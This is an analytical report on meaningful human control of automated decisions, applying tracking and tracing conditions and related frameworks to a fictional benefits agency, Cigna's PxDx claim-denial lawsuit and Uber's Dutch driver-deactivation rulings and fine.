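Cigna disputes this account. In a statement in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company describes PxDx as a simple, industry-standard process that speeds up payments to clinicians for common and relatively cheap tests and treatments, and denies that AI or an algorithm powers it. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna's motion to dismiss the lawsuit called the ProPublica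 article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

A fixed list of procedures and diagnoses can replace a doctor's attention to the patient just as AI can, so it doesn't matter here whether PxDx counts as AI. The low cost of the treatments is a better defence, since many patients might be happy for an insurer to settle small claims by a published rule if it worked quickly and corrected its mistakes. But Cigna's terms required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary, and patients could reasonably expect the company to follow them.

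At the end of March 2025, the federal judge Dale Drozd let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go forward because of that requirement, Courthouse News reported. He dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had improperly denied them benefits, but let them amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

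Three of the plaintiffs lacked standing on some counts because they couldn't disprove Cigna's assertion that it hadn't used PxDx on their claims. Cigna said it tells the doctor and the patient whenever it uses PxDx. The dispute shows how hard it can be for a patient to establish whether a human looked at their case, so an examiner should check what the denial letters disclose.

The docket in Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al. v. Cigna Corporation et al* lists an order of dismissal on 13 August 2026, but the litigation continued. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to approve a class of 3 million members. Their allegations remain unproven.

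### What affected people think

Research commissioned by the ICO on public attitudes to automated recruitment found a tension between wanting the efficiency of automation and needing to keep human oversight. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The survey suggests that many applicants are rejected without a human considering them, but it doesn't show how applicants feel about this.

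*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns et al., 2018) gives more detail about what people object to. Participants in a laboratory thought aloud about algorithmic decisions in several scenarios, with different styles of explanation. Many reacted first to the lack of a human touch, and found the decisions impersonal or dehumanising. One complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". Comments like these show which complaints people have, but not how common each one is. The participants were also judging scenarios, and someone who has just lost her benefit might care more about getting it back than about whether a person or an algorithm took it away.

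Huq cites work by the psychologist Tom Tyler in which people who had a chance to be heard by an official were more likely to comply with the law later. Other researchers have recently challenged the evidence. Even if the effect is real and gives the state a reason to listen, it doesn't show that the state wrongs people by not listening.

People can also prefer human decisions for reasons that have little to do with dignity. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, it went back to having people choose where to dig, and they found far fewer defective pipes. The residents may have had good reasons to distrust the tool, but choosing where to dig didn't require anyone to consider a resident's life story.

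People can wrongly believe that someone attended to their case, or that no one did. A claimant who gets a warm, detailed reply may feel that somebody listened, even if software wrote it and no human read her letter. Another may feel ignored because she lost, although the reviewer spent an hour on her case. To reduce this second problem, an examiner should compare people who had the same outcome.

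The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may also change, in time giving way to demands for decisions by AI. Satisfaction surveys would then improve even if agencies treated claimants no differently. The wrong would disappear only if it depended on what people expect. Some signs of respect, like taking off a hat, are conventions that stop mattering once nobody expects them. But a person's explanation probably still deserves consideration even if she no longer expects it to get any.

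Claimants can report what happened more reliably than they can judge how much attention someone gave their case. An examiner will therefore learn more by asking them when the notice arrived, whether anyone answered the telephone, and whether the letter dealt with their main point than by asking whether they felt respected.

### Attention and outcomes can come apart

Suppose reviewer A reads every letter, phones claimants who ask for a call, and answers their main points in writing. Her reviews could pass every part of the test for individual attention, but the agency would still make more errors in total than it would without her. Some of her mistakes might come from listening, if she believed claimants whose stories were moving but untrue.

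Suppose reviewer B checks each claimant's reported income against a payroll register and never opens a letter. She is still much better than the other reviewer at correcting errors, but she confirms 950 cancellations without considering anything those claimants wrote. Most of their letters would have made no difference, but in some of the 55 cases she gets wrong, the letter may have contained a deciding fact that the register lacked.

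## Can tracking and tracing serve as one test for every aim?

Reviewers A and B would each pass a test that the other fails. A single standard covering error correction, accountability and dignity would simplify an examiner's work. The best-developed candidate is the pair of conditions, tracking and tracing, that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published in 2018. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but say their ideas apply equally to automated decisions based on machine learning.

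### Guidance control

Both conditions come from a theory about ordinary human actions. Some philosophers, called compatibilists, think people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes, such as genes and upbringing, explain it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a compatibilist theory because it doesn't base responsibility on a special power to escape such causes. Handing part of a decision to a machine therefore doesn't automatically end human responsibility for it.

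The theory they chose is Fischer and Ravizza's account of *guidance control*. A person has guidance control over an action if the mental process behind it meets two requirements. First, the process must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Someone with agoraphobia may recognise that he ought to help a person in trouble in the street, but be unable to act on that reason because his phobia keeps him in the house. This requirement concerns how the process tends to work, so a person can meet it even if, like Frankfurt's Jones, she had no real alternative at the time.

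Second, the person must make the process her own by taking responsibility for it. She has to see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react to her morally because of those effects, and she needs proper evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because she chose to rely on the coin knowing it was random. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons very well but still fail this condition, because the reasons are somebody else's.

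Fischer and Ravizza developed their theory for a single mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it to a whole system of people, software and devices, which they treat as the process through which humans act. At the fictional benefits agency, the system would include the model, the files, the reviewer and the manager who sets her caseload. They turn responsiveness to reasons into the tracking condition and ownership into the tracing condition.

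### Tracking

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan is watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final. While she makes coffee, rain stops the match and the broadcaster switches to a recording of last year's final between the same players. She comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, turns off the television and concludes that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she doesn't know that he won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

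Nozick therefore adds two conditions to the requirement that a belief be true. The person would not hold the belief if it were false, and she would hold it if it were true, even in somewhat different circumstances. A thermometer works this way, because its reading would be different if the temperature were different.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the point with a program that distinguishes photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classifies new pictures correctly, but it only detects snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would classify a husky in snow as a wolf. To track the right property, it would have to classify the animals correctly against many backgrounds.

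The agency's model could have the same fault. Suppose most claimants who change their address have moved for a job, and the model recommends stopping the benefit of anyone who moves. It might be right about 900 of 1,000 claimants. But it would also recommend stopping the benefit of a woman who moved to a shelter to escape a violent partner.

A system must track both facts and reasons. For example, it has to register whether the woman has found work and, if she hasn't, keep paying her, as the relevant moral reasons require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires the system to respond to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and people must be able to demonstrate and verify that it does. This applies however many layers of software and equipment separate the humans from the effects. The system need not be infallible, but somebody has to set a reasonable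 threshold for how reliably it must respond.

The definition requires only that the reasons be human. They may belong to a designer, a programmer or a legislator instead of the person operating the system. A self-driving car can be under meaningful human control while ignoring its owner's eccentric reading of the traffic rules, as long as it follows the rules public authorities have set. At the agency, the reasons could be those parliament had for deciding who should get the benefit. The agency can also help the system track these reasons without improving the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists. The agency could similarly send every file with a change of address straight to a caseworker.

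Tracking and tracing are necessary for meaningful human control, but such control is not enough to make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They count the tracking condition as met because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong.

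This verdict is hard to reconcile with the word "relevant". The weapon fails to track the relevant reasons if they come from the laws of war, but succeeds if they come from the commander's goals. Similarly, if the benefits agency had a savings target and its model picked out the people least likely to appeal, the system would pass if the relevant reason was the target and fail if it was the claimants' entitlement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition may disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which values the system should follow.

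### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone. He is still responsible, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers say his responsibility traces back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, the responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

With complex technology, tracing has to cover several people. Pilots of modern aircraft normally defer to the collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot should check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and then can't avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missed check. But he also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so the failure may be theirs. Designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

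The tracing condition requires at least one human, among those who design the system or interact with it, who meets both of these requirements:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and the effects its use may have in the world.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards her because of those effects and her role.

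The same person must both understand the system and feel responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits very well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders know these decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Between them, the programmers and commanders have the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility, but no one person has both, so nobody is in control.

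At the agency, the engineers might know that the model misreads back wages and assume that the reviewer corrects it. The reviewer might accept that she is responsible for each cancellation but believe that the model's income figures are reliable. Making her liable wouldn't help. The agency would have to tell her about the fault or make the engineers responsible for its effects.

Giving one person enough knowledge can be difficult. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the risk that the enemy will tamper with it, and whether the general's staff could switch it off at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who cite the list, doubt that commanders can assess all this merely because a procedure requires it.

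The phrase "in a position to understand" also makes the condition easier to meet. Suppose the auditor's report on back wages has been in the director's inbox, unopened, for a month. She is in a position to understand the fault, which is a good reason to blame her for the cancellations it causes. But she can't explain those cancellations to anyone. An examiner testing for answerability should therefore require that the person actually understands.

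### What the conditions cover at the agency

To test for tracking, an examiner could make two copies of each of 50 closed files that differ only in how they describe a large payment. One copy lists it as regular wages, which end the claimant's entitlement, and the other lists it as back wages, which don't. She then sends both copies through the whole process, including the reviewer. If the system tracks the difference, it stops the benefit in the first case and continues it in the second.

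Suppose the model recommends stopping the benefit in every copy, and reviewer A rejects 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations and none of the right ones. In the other 30 pairs, the agency stops the benefit in both copies, so the system tracks the difference poorly. The engineers then correct the model, and 48 of the 50 pairs come out correctly even though a new reviewer confirms everything without opening a file. The agency now meets any reasonable threshold for tracking on this point without a competent reviewer.

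That is the right result for anyone who only wants fewer wrongful cancellations. It also gives credit to people like the auditor, whose work improves the model. And if a manager secretly reinstated all of reviewer B's rejections, comparing the paired files would reveal this, while a test of her competence would not. But tracking can't show whether a reviewer helps, so an agency that claims she catches mistakes still has to measure her competence and counterfactual impact.

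Tracking can reveal a weakness before it shows up in a count of errors. A model that relied on changes of address could have a good record for years and then fail when a new shelter opened in the district. The monthly figures would show this only after people had lost their money, but an examiner could find it beforehand by testing the model on a pair of files with different reasons for moving. The examiner has to think of the right pair, though, and nobody can try every possible background.

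Tracing is much closer to accountability. An examiner who asks for a named person, and then finds out what that person knew and whether she accepts her role, has checked most of what accountability requires. The tracing condition is less explicit about the power to refuse, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say it should ensure that some people are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, not only that there is someone to blame afterwards.

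The condition does not require anyone to explain an individual decision. The agency's director, who understands the model and answers for using it, meets the condition without reading any case files. If a claimant asks why her benefit stopped, the director can explain why the agency uses the model but not why the model produced that result for her. Tracing establishes accountability for running the system, but the agency needs more than tracing if it also wants to answer for each cancellation.

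Neither tracking nor tracing requires anyone to consider what a claimant says. Suppose the model is almost always right for the right reasons, and the director understands it and takes responsibility for it, but nobody opens the claimants' letters. Entitled people keep their benefits, and someone will answer for the system if it fails. On the most natural reading, the agency meets both conditions.

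Wilson and colleagues took their three concerns from Eggert's work on military systems. For those systems, tracking addresses compliance, because a weapon that tracked the laws of war would obey them, and tracing addresses responsibility, but dignity has no condition of its own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list the objection that machines should never control life and death, however advanced they are, but their account leaves open the possibility that a highly autonomous weapon could remain under meaningful human control. People who hold that objection would say the account permits what they oppose.

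### Is respect one of the reasons to be tracked?

A defender of the conditions could reply that respect for the claimant is itself a relevant moral reason, so an agency that ignores letters fails the tracking condition because it doesn't respond to that reason. The definition allows this reading. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a robot in health care should respond more to a user's distress than a robot in a shop, so they don't restrict tracking to accuracy.

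The reply works, but an examiner who accepts it still has to decide what respect requires. Suppose software reads the claimant's letter, finds that she has moved to a shelter, and recommends that her benefit continue. The system has responded to her explanation, which is enough if respect means that the explanation should count. But if respect means that a person should consider it, the system has failed, because nobody has read the letter. To choose between these verdicts, the examiner has to know what the review is supposed to do for claimants under the agency's policy or the law, because she can't settle the question by looking more closely at the system.

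The "if it were otherwise" form also fits dignity less well than entitlement. Entitlement depends on a claimant's circumstances, so an examiner can change a fact and see whether the decision changes. But every claimant has the same reason to want a hearing, including those who will rightly lose their benefit whatever they say. For those claimants, the examiner would have to look for other responses, such as whether a reviewer who reads that a claimant is losing his sight arranges for large print. This is the test for individual attention, and the examiner would carry it out the same way if it were called a test of tracking.

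A defender could put accountability under tracking in the same way, by treating the claimant's interest in an explanation as another relevant reason. Tracking would then cover every aim, but only because it would require the system to respond to whatever matters. It would work as a general description of good oversight, but an examiner would still have to choose an aim before she could test for it. Sterz and colleagues' standard of "risk mitigation" has the same difficulty, since the examiner must first say which risk she means.

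A general description is still useful. If the agency's statement of purpose mentions only accurate payments, asking which other reasons are relevant might prompt someone to point out that nobody reads the letters.

### Whose reasons count?

Some writers use "reasons" to mean people's plans and intentions, which philosophers call motivating reasons. Others mean the considerations that really count for or against an action, which philosophers call normative reasons. The director's motivating reason for stopping a payment may be that she wants to meet a savings target. If the claimant is entitled to the money, she has a strong normative reason to continue the payment.

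Herman Veluwenkamp, whose proposal Kozlovski discusses, argues that systems should track normative reasons. The model that picks out people who are unlikely to appeal would then fail the test, because it follows the director's motives very well but doesn't respond to the claimants' entitlement. The unlawful attack would also fail, contrary to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say.

Kozlovski objects that ignoring people's own motives can be wrong. If a gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose the money for his child's education, he is making a terrible decision, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse. However, respect for a person's choices is itself a normative reason, which weakens the objection. If a claimant gives up a benefit she is entitled to because she would rather not depend on the state, the agency should make sure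 she knows what she is giving up, but it has a good reason to let her, even if it thinks she is making a mistake.

Veluwenkamp also distinguishes reasons that apply only to particular people from "agent-neutral" reasons, which apply to anyone who could act on them. A man who should visit a patient because she is his mother has a reason of the first kind. The reason to keep paying an entitled claimant is plausibly agent-neutral, since it applies equally to the legislator, the director and the reviewer. Tracking can show that the system responds to this reason, but not which of them is in control. An examiner who wants to know who is responsible has to rely on tracing, and can't use tracking instead if tracing fails.

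### When reasons don't settle the choice

Kozlovski's main objection is that the relevant reasons often fail to pick out one best option, which he calls reasons underdetermination. He uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better than the other, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, but the person might well be just as undecided after the raise.

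Public decisions can also lack a single right answer. Kozlovski imagines an officer who has to respond to a mutiny by unpaid soldiers. Negotiation and punishment may both be defensible, and he thinks it would be absurd to give justice and deterrence exact weights and calculate the best response. At the benefits agency, most decisions about entitlement have a right answer, but hardship payments may not. Suppose there is money for one more payment this month, and it could go to a family behind on its rent or a man who can't afford to heat his home. If the reasons don't favour either of them, there is no single correct response for the system to track.

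Existing proposals for applying the tracking condition don't solve this problem. Normative reasons often leave a choice open. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose a scale from "proximal" reasons, such as a driver's wish to steer by hand, to "distal" ones, such as society's interest in safe roads. Under one simple rule, a car follows the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their example, the car lets its owner Lucy take the wheel but takes back control when she fails to slow down for an obstruction. At the agency, a manager's wish to clear the backlog by Friday would similarly give way to parliament's wish that entitled people keep their money.

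Kozlovski argues that such a scale would have to measure reasons in a common unit, and they have none. But Lucy's car needs only an order of priority, which doesn't require a unit. The harder problem is that two distal reasons can conflict, and the scale doesn't determine which should come first. Parliament may want the agency to correct as many errors as possible and also to give everyone a hearing, but a reviewer with nine minutes a file can't always do both.

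Underdetermination is less damaging as an objection to the condition itself. An examiner can still check that the system never chooses an option that the reasons rule out. The system would fail if it gave the hardship payment to someone with large savings, but it could pass by choosing either of the two needy households. She should be more concerned about what happens when the system makes many such choices. Ten caseworkers would probably favour the rent in some cases and the heating in others, but software with a fixed weighting might favour the rent every time, so that nobody with a cold home received the money.

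Choosing that weighting is a policy decision, and someone should be accountable for it. Kozlovski mentions two ways to make such choices. The agency could adopt one of several acceptable definitions of hardship, or it could commit itself to an option, as the philosopher Ruth Chang suggests people do when neither option is better. He also mentions a proposal that AI systems make no recommendation in such cases, which he worries would make them much less useful. But the agency could send a few hardship cases a month to a caseworker without much difficulty.

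### Attempts to make the conditions measurable

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn the conditions into something engineers can work with. They came from fields including engineering, philosophy and design, and they developed four properties by brainstorming solutions and grouping them into themes:

- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets out the situations in which it may operate, morally as well as technically, and it stays within those limits.
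- The people and the software have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities.
- The relevant people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Explicit links connect what the software does to decisions by humans who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The second property can help find the cause of an error. At the benefits agency, the model may treat any money that reaches a claimant's account as income, while the reviewer takes "income" to mean regular earnings. When the screen shows "income above limit", she confirms the stop because she thinks the model has already excluded back wages. An examiner could find this mismatch by asking the engineers and the reviewer separately what "income" means.

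For the third property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier research on human and machine control that a person's authority should not exceed her ability, and her responsibility should not exceed her authority. In one of their scenarios, software scores job applicants' video interviews based on facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark but gets no explanation of the scores, so he has far more authority than ability to use it well.

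This rule protects people from being blamed for things they couldn't control, such as the 50 wrongful stops that reviewer A lacked the time or evidence to detect. But an organisation could misuse it by keeping everyone ignorant and then claiming that nobody has enough ability to be responsible. The tracing condition isn't met if everyone is let off, so the agency should either give A more time and better files or make the manager answer for the cases A can't check.

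Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that judging whether a system stays within its moral domain is "not a binary check", because people disagree about moral limits and some relevant considerations can't be quantified. Defining the domain also means choosing aims. In the recruitment scenario, the employer might want less discrimination and more applicants, while the applicants might want control over how they present themselves. The designers have to decide which of these aims belong in the domain before anyone can check whether the system respects them.

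The fourth property is stricter than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. It requires that the links be open to inspection, not only that a suitable person exists somewhere in the organisation. An examiner at the benefits agency could ask for the record of who decided to count every payment as income and what that person knew about back wages at the time.

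In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) seeks an approach that works in any field. The paper draws on research about weapons, automated driving and health care, and on related ideas such as certification and the right to contest automated decisions. Calvert points out that a framework which considers only the operator leaves out designers, regulators and others who influence a system from further away.

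Calvert also describes a 2024 model, by Calvert and others, that quantifies the tracing condition for automated vehicles. It breaks the driving system into components and evaluates how far each human involved can exert meaningful control. The scores could help an agency compare two designs or see whether training has helped, but somebody still has to judge how much understanding deserves a high score.

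Combining the scores would be risky. Suppose an examiner rates people at the benefits agency from 0 to 10. The engineers get 9 for understanding the model and 1 for accepting responsibility, while the reviewer gets 1 and 9. Both average 5, which looks mediocre but tolerable.

At a second office, a newly hired engineer scores 1 on both measures and the reviewer scores 9 on both. The averages are again 5, but only the second office meets the tracing condition, because one person there both understands the model and accepts responsibility. An examiner should therefore look at each person's scores separately.

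### Three roles instead of two conditions

Amoroso and Tamburrini write in the same debate about weapons, but they start from the separate reasons for wanting a human involved. As a "fail-safe actor", the human prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive damage. As an "accountability attractor", the human makes it possible for a court to hold someone criminally responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that a moral agent rather than a machine makes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. These roles correspond closely to error correction, accountability and dignity.

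Their argument for the fail-safe role gives a reason to keep a reviewer even when tracking is good. A machine that made fewer mistakes than humans on average could still make some that a human would easily avoid. Researchers have found image classifiers that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. This is a good reason to look for a human who can catch such errors, but the benefits agency would still have to test its reviewer with seeded errors to find out whether she does.

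All three roles must be filled for every weapon, but the amount of control this requires varies. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a five-level scale from Noel Sharkey, and the table adds rough equivalents at the agency.

| Control over a weapon | Equivalent at the agency | When they would allow it for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A human selects the target and starts the attack | A caseworker finds and decides the cases herself | By default |
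| A program suggests targets and a human chooses | The model offers several options and a caseworker chooses | By default |
| A program selects a target and a human must approve it | The model recommends a stop and a reviewer confirms it | By international agreement, for example where humans chose the targets during planning |
| A program attacks unless a human stops it | The payment stops on Friday unless a reviewer objects | By international agreement, and only for defence against objects such as missiles |
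| A program attacks without further human involvement | The payment stops automatically | Not at all, unless tight limits on time and place mean that humans have in effect chosen the target |

They reject any single level of human control for all weapons. The Dutch government has argued that human control during planning is enough, but Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radar, and civilians may arrive after the launch. A ban on all autonomy would be too strict, because it would cover systems that only shoot down incoming missiles.

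The criticism of the Dutch position also applies to an agency that relies on its director to meet the tracing condition. She may have fully understood the model when she approved it in January. But if employers start reporting wages differently in June, her understanding will be out of date, and someone who works more closely with the files has to notice the change.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose if-then "bridge rules" to connect the roles with particular weapons. The "if" part describes the weapon's task, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of control. The agency could write similar rules. If a benefit ends on a child's eighteenth birthday and the agency can restore a wrongly stopped payment within a day, then the payment may stop unless a reviewer objects. If the decision depends on hardship, then a caseworker must choose among the options herself.

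To suit an agency that decides hardship cases, the model needs an added rule that the caseworker consider what the claimant has said before she decides. The model requires a moral agency enactor to make the decision, but she doesn't have to hear from the person it affects, which would rarely be possible in an attack. A caseworker could therefore fill that role without opening a claimant's letter.

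## Using the tests together on one process

Uber's dismissal of drivers it suspected of fraud is a useful example for applying every test. Two Dutch courts considered the same human review and reached opposite conclusions. A regulator has since fined the company over an earlier stage of the process that had no human reviewer.

### What Uber's software and staff did

Four drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber permanently closed their accounts. *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the process as Uber presented it. Software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber's protocols required them to consider facts the software hadn't supplied before confirming or ruling out fraud. According to another law firm, De Clercq, both employees had to agree to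 a deactivation, so either could have kept a driver's account open.

As described, this is a strong gate. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description and found that there had been "meaningful human intervention". The drivers had not contested that description, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius's (2021) commentary on the judgments.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. For three of the four drivers, it held that Uber's decision was solely automated and infringed Article 22 of the GDPR. Fountain Court Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

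Uber said its risk team in Kraków investigated every case by hand. But it didn't explain how the employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, another case summary, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation. A press release from the drivers' side, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, adds that Uber didn't make the employees' qualifications clear.

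Less is known about the employees' powers. If both had to agree, each had a veto, but neither BDK Advokati nor WageIndicator reports how often anyone used it or what happened to those who did.

In its messages, Uber told the fourth driver (plaintiff 3 in the summary) what he had supposedly done but gave the others no specific details. Uber also said that it had interviewed him before closing his account, and he didn't dispute this. The court therefore considered it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened.

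### The fine of August 2026

The judgments concern permanent deactivation. A fraud signal could also cost a driver his income earlier, when the software suspended his account.

Sterling reported for Reuters on 21 August 2026, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber €825 million. The authority confirmed the decision later that day. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, gives the exact sum as €824,990,000. CNIL cooperated on the case after receiving a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

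The authority found that Uber's software made two kinds of decision without any human intervention. It temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and it deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. The authority also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about these decisions, which it made between 2018 and 2022. PPC Land (2026) reports that, according to the authority, Uber has since stopped the practice.

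Uber disputes the decision. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that drivers could contest them, and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, including for low ratings. The company called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one ground for deactivation, so it doesn't show how many drivers the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. Uber has appealed, PPC Land reports, and Sterling notes that courts often reduce or reverse such fines after years of litigation.

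The harm depends partly on how long the suspensions lasted. A wrongly suspended driver who is cleared within an hour may lose one fare, but one who waits two weeks may be unable to pay his rent. An examiner would therefore want to know the longest delays as well as the average. She should also ask what would have happened if the software had waited. Immediate suspension is easier to defend when a stranger may be using a driver's account to pick up passengers than when a driver may have taken a long route to increase the fare.

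### A verdict for each aim

The table separates tests the process failed from tests for which Uber or the court produced no adequate evidence. The regulator made the findings on temporary suspension, and Uber is appealing them.

| Test | Temporary suspension for suspected fraud | Permanent deactivation, three drivers | Permanent deactivation, interviewed driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | No human check beforehand; later corrections unknown | Not shown | Not shown |
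| Accountability | Failed: drivers lacked adequate information | Failed on answerability; authority not shown | Uber gave some reasons; authority not shown |
| Dignity | Failed: no human considered the case beforehand | Failed: no sign that Uber heard them | Partly passed: Uber heard him, but it is unknown whether what he said could change the decision |
| Tracking | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
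| Tracing | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

**Error correction.** To judge whether the risk team corrected the software's errors, an examiner would need to know how many drivers the software wrongly flagged and how many of those the team cleared. A ruling that a decision was solely automated doesn't show that the decision was wrong, and better evidence of the employees' qualifications would not have shown whether they corrected errors.

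The rule that two people must agree could help a lot or not at all. Suppose each employee catches 45% of wrong fraud signals, as reviewer B does with wrong recommendations at the fictional benefits agency. If the two work independently, both will miss the same error about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55), so together they will catch about 70%. If the second employee sees the first one's decision and always follows it, the pair will catch only 45%. An examiner should therefore check what the second employee sees when making the decision.

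**Accountability.** The three drivers could not learn from Uber's messages what they had supposedly done. When they asked for more information, Uber said that disclosing it would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time") (Metikoš, 2023) describes what the court required of Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, in three related cases. The companies could not withhold everything as a trade secret. They had to disclose the factors they took into account and, in general terms, their relative weight, and a driver had to be able to understand the reasons for the decision.

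In October 2023 a court ruled that Uber had failed to comply with the April decision and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* reports that Uber again relied on trade secrets and said that human teams had reviewed the decisions. The second defence weakens the first. An employee who has investigated a case should be able to say which trip looked fraudulent and why the driver's likely excuse doesn't hold. That explanation might reveal a little about what Uber looks for, but much less than publishing the software's rules would.

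The interviewed driver had less success with his request for information, because the court tied the right to an explanation of the software's logic to solely automated decisions and accepted that a human had intervened in his. Metikoš criticises this reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a human makes, and prefers the Austrian data protection authority's broader view. Under the Dutch court's reading, a company that gives a driver an interview may owe him less of an explanation. An examiner should therefore test accountability separately, even when a court has accepted the human review.

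The failure on the dignity test is the best supported, because the court saw no evidence that Uber had given the three drivers a chance to express their views. The process would fail this test even if all three had committed fraud. The interviewed driver had a hearing, but the summaries don't show whether the interviewer took part in the decision or whether the driver's answers could have saved his account.

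**Tracking and tracing.** Sterling reports that Uber's systems suspended some drivers after classifying their detours as unnecessary. To test for tracking, an examiner could prepare two trips with the same extra mileage, one of them to avoid a closed road. A rule based only on mileage would flag both, but the process could still distinguish them if staff had traffic data or asked the driver. Neither summary of the judgment describes such a test. For tracing, neither summary names anyone who understood the software's limits and accepted that drivers could hold them to account. Uber may well employ such a person, but its payment of a fine is not evidence that it does.

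### When one reviewer can't serve every aim

Uber could have phoned the three drivers before dismissing them. A call might have helped with every aim, since a driver who explains a detour can also correct an error. But when an office has too little time for its cases, doing more for one aim can mean doing less for another.

Suppose it takes 20 minutes to read one of the fictional benefits agency's files in full. In her 150 hours a month, reviewer A could then read 450 of the 1,000 files in full, instead of spending nine minutes on every file. The agency might choose the 450 in which the model is most likely to be wrong, such as those with an unusual one-off payment.

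Suppose these files contain 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations. With full reading, A catches 60% of those 80, or 48, but also wrongly reverses 10 correct recommendations. The agency then makes 52 wrongful stops and 10 wrongful payments, or 62 errors in total. With her nine-minute review, it makes 80 wrongful stops and 30 wrongful payments, or 110 errors. Full reading reduces both kinds of error, so it is better for error correction however the agency weighs them.

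The drawback is that 550 people lose their benefits without anyone looking at their files. The model is right about 530 of them and wrong about 20. Nobody at the agency can give reasons for any of these cancellations beyond what the model produced, although the director can explain why A didn't read the files. The cancellations would also legally count as automated, so the agency would need a legal basis and safeguards for them.

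#### More staff

Reading every file in full would take about 333 hours, which is 183 more than the agency has. If A's colleagues also caught 60% of the errors in the other 550 files, they would prevent 12 more wrongful stops. But A also wrongly reversed 10 of the 370 correct recommendations she read, and at that rate her colleagues would wrongly reverse about 14 of the other 530. Total errors would rise from 62 to 64.

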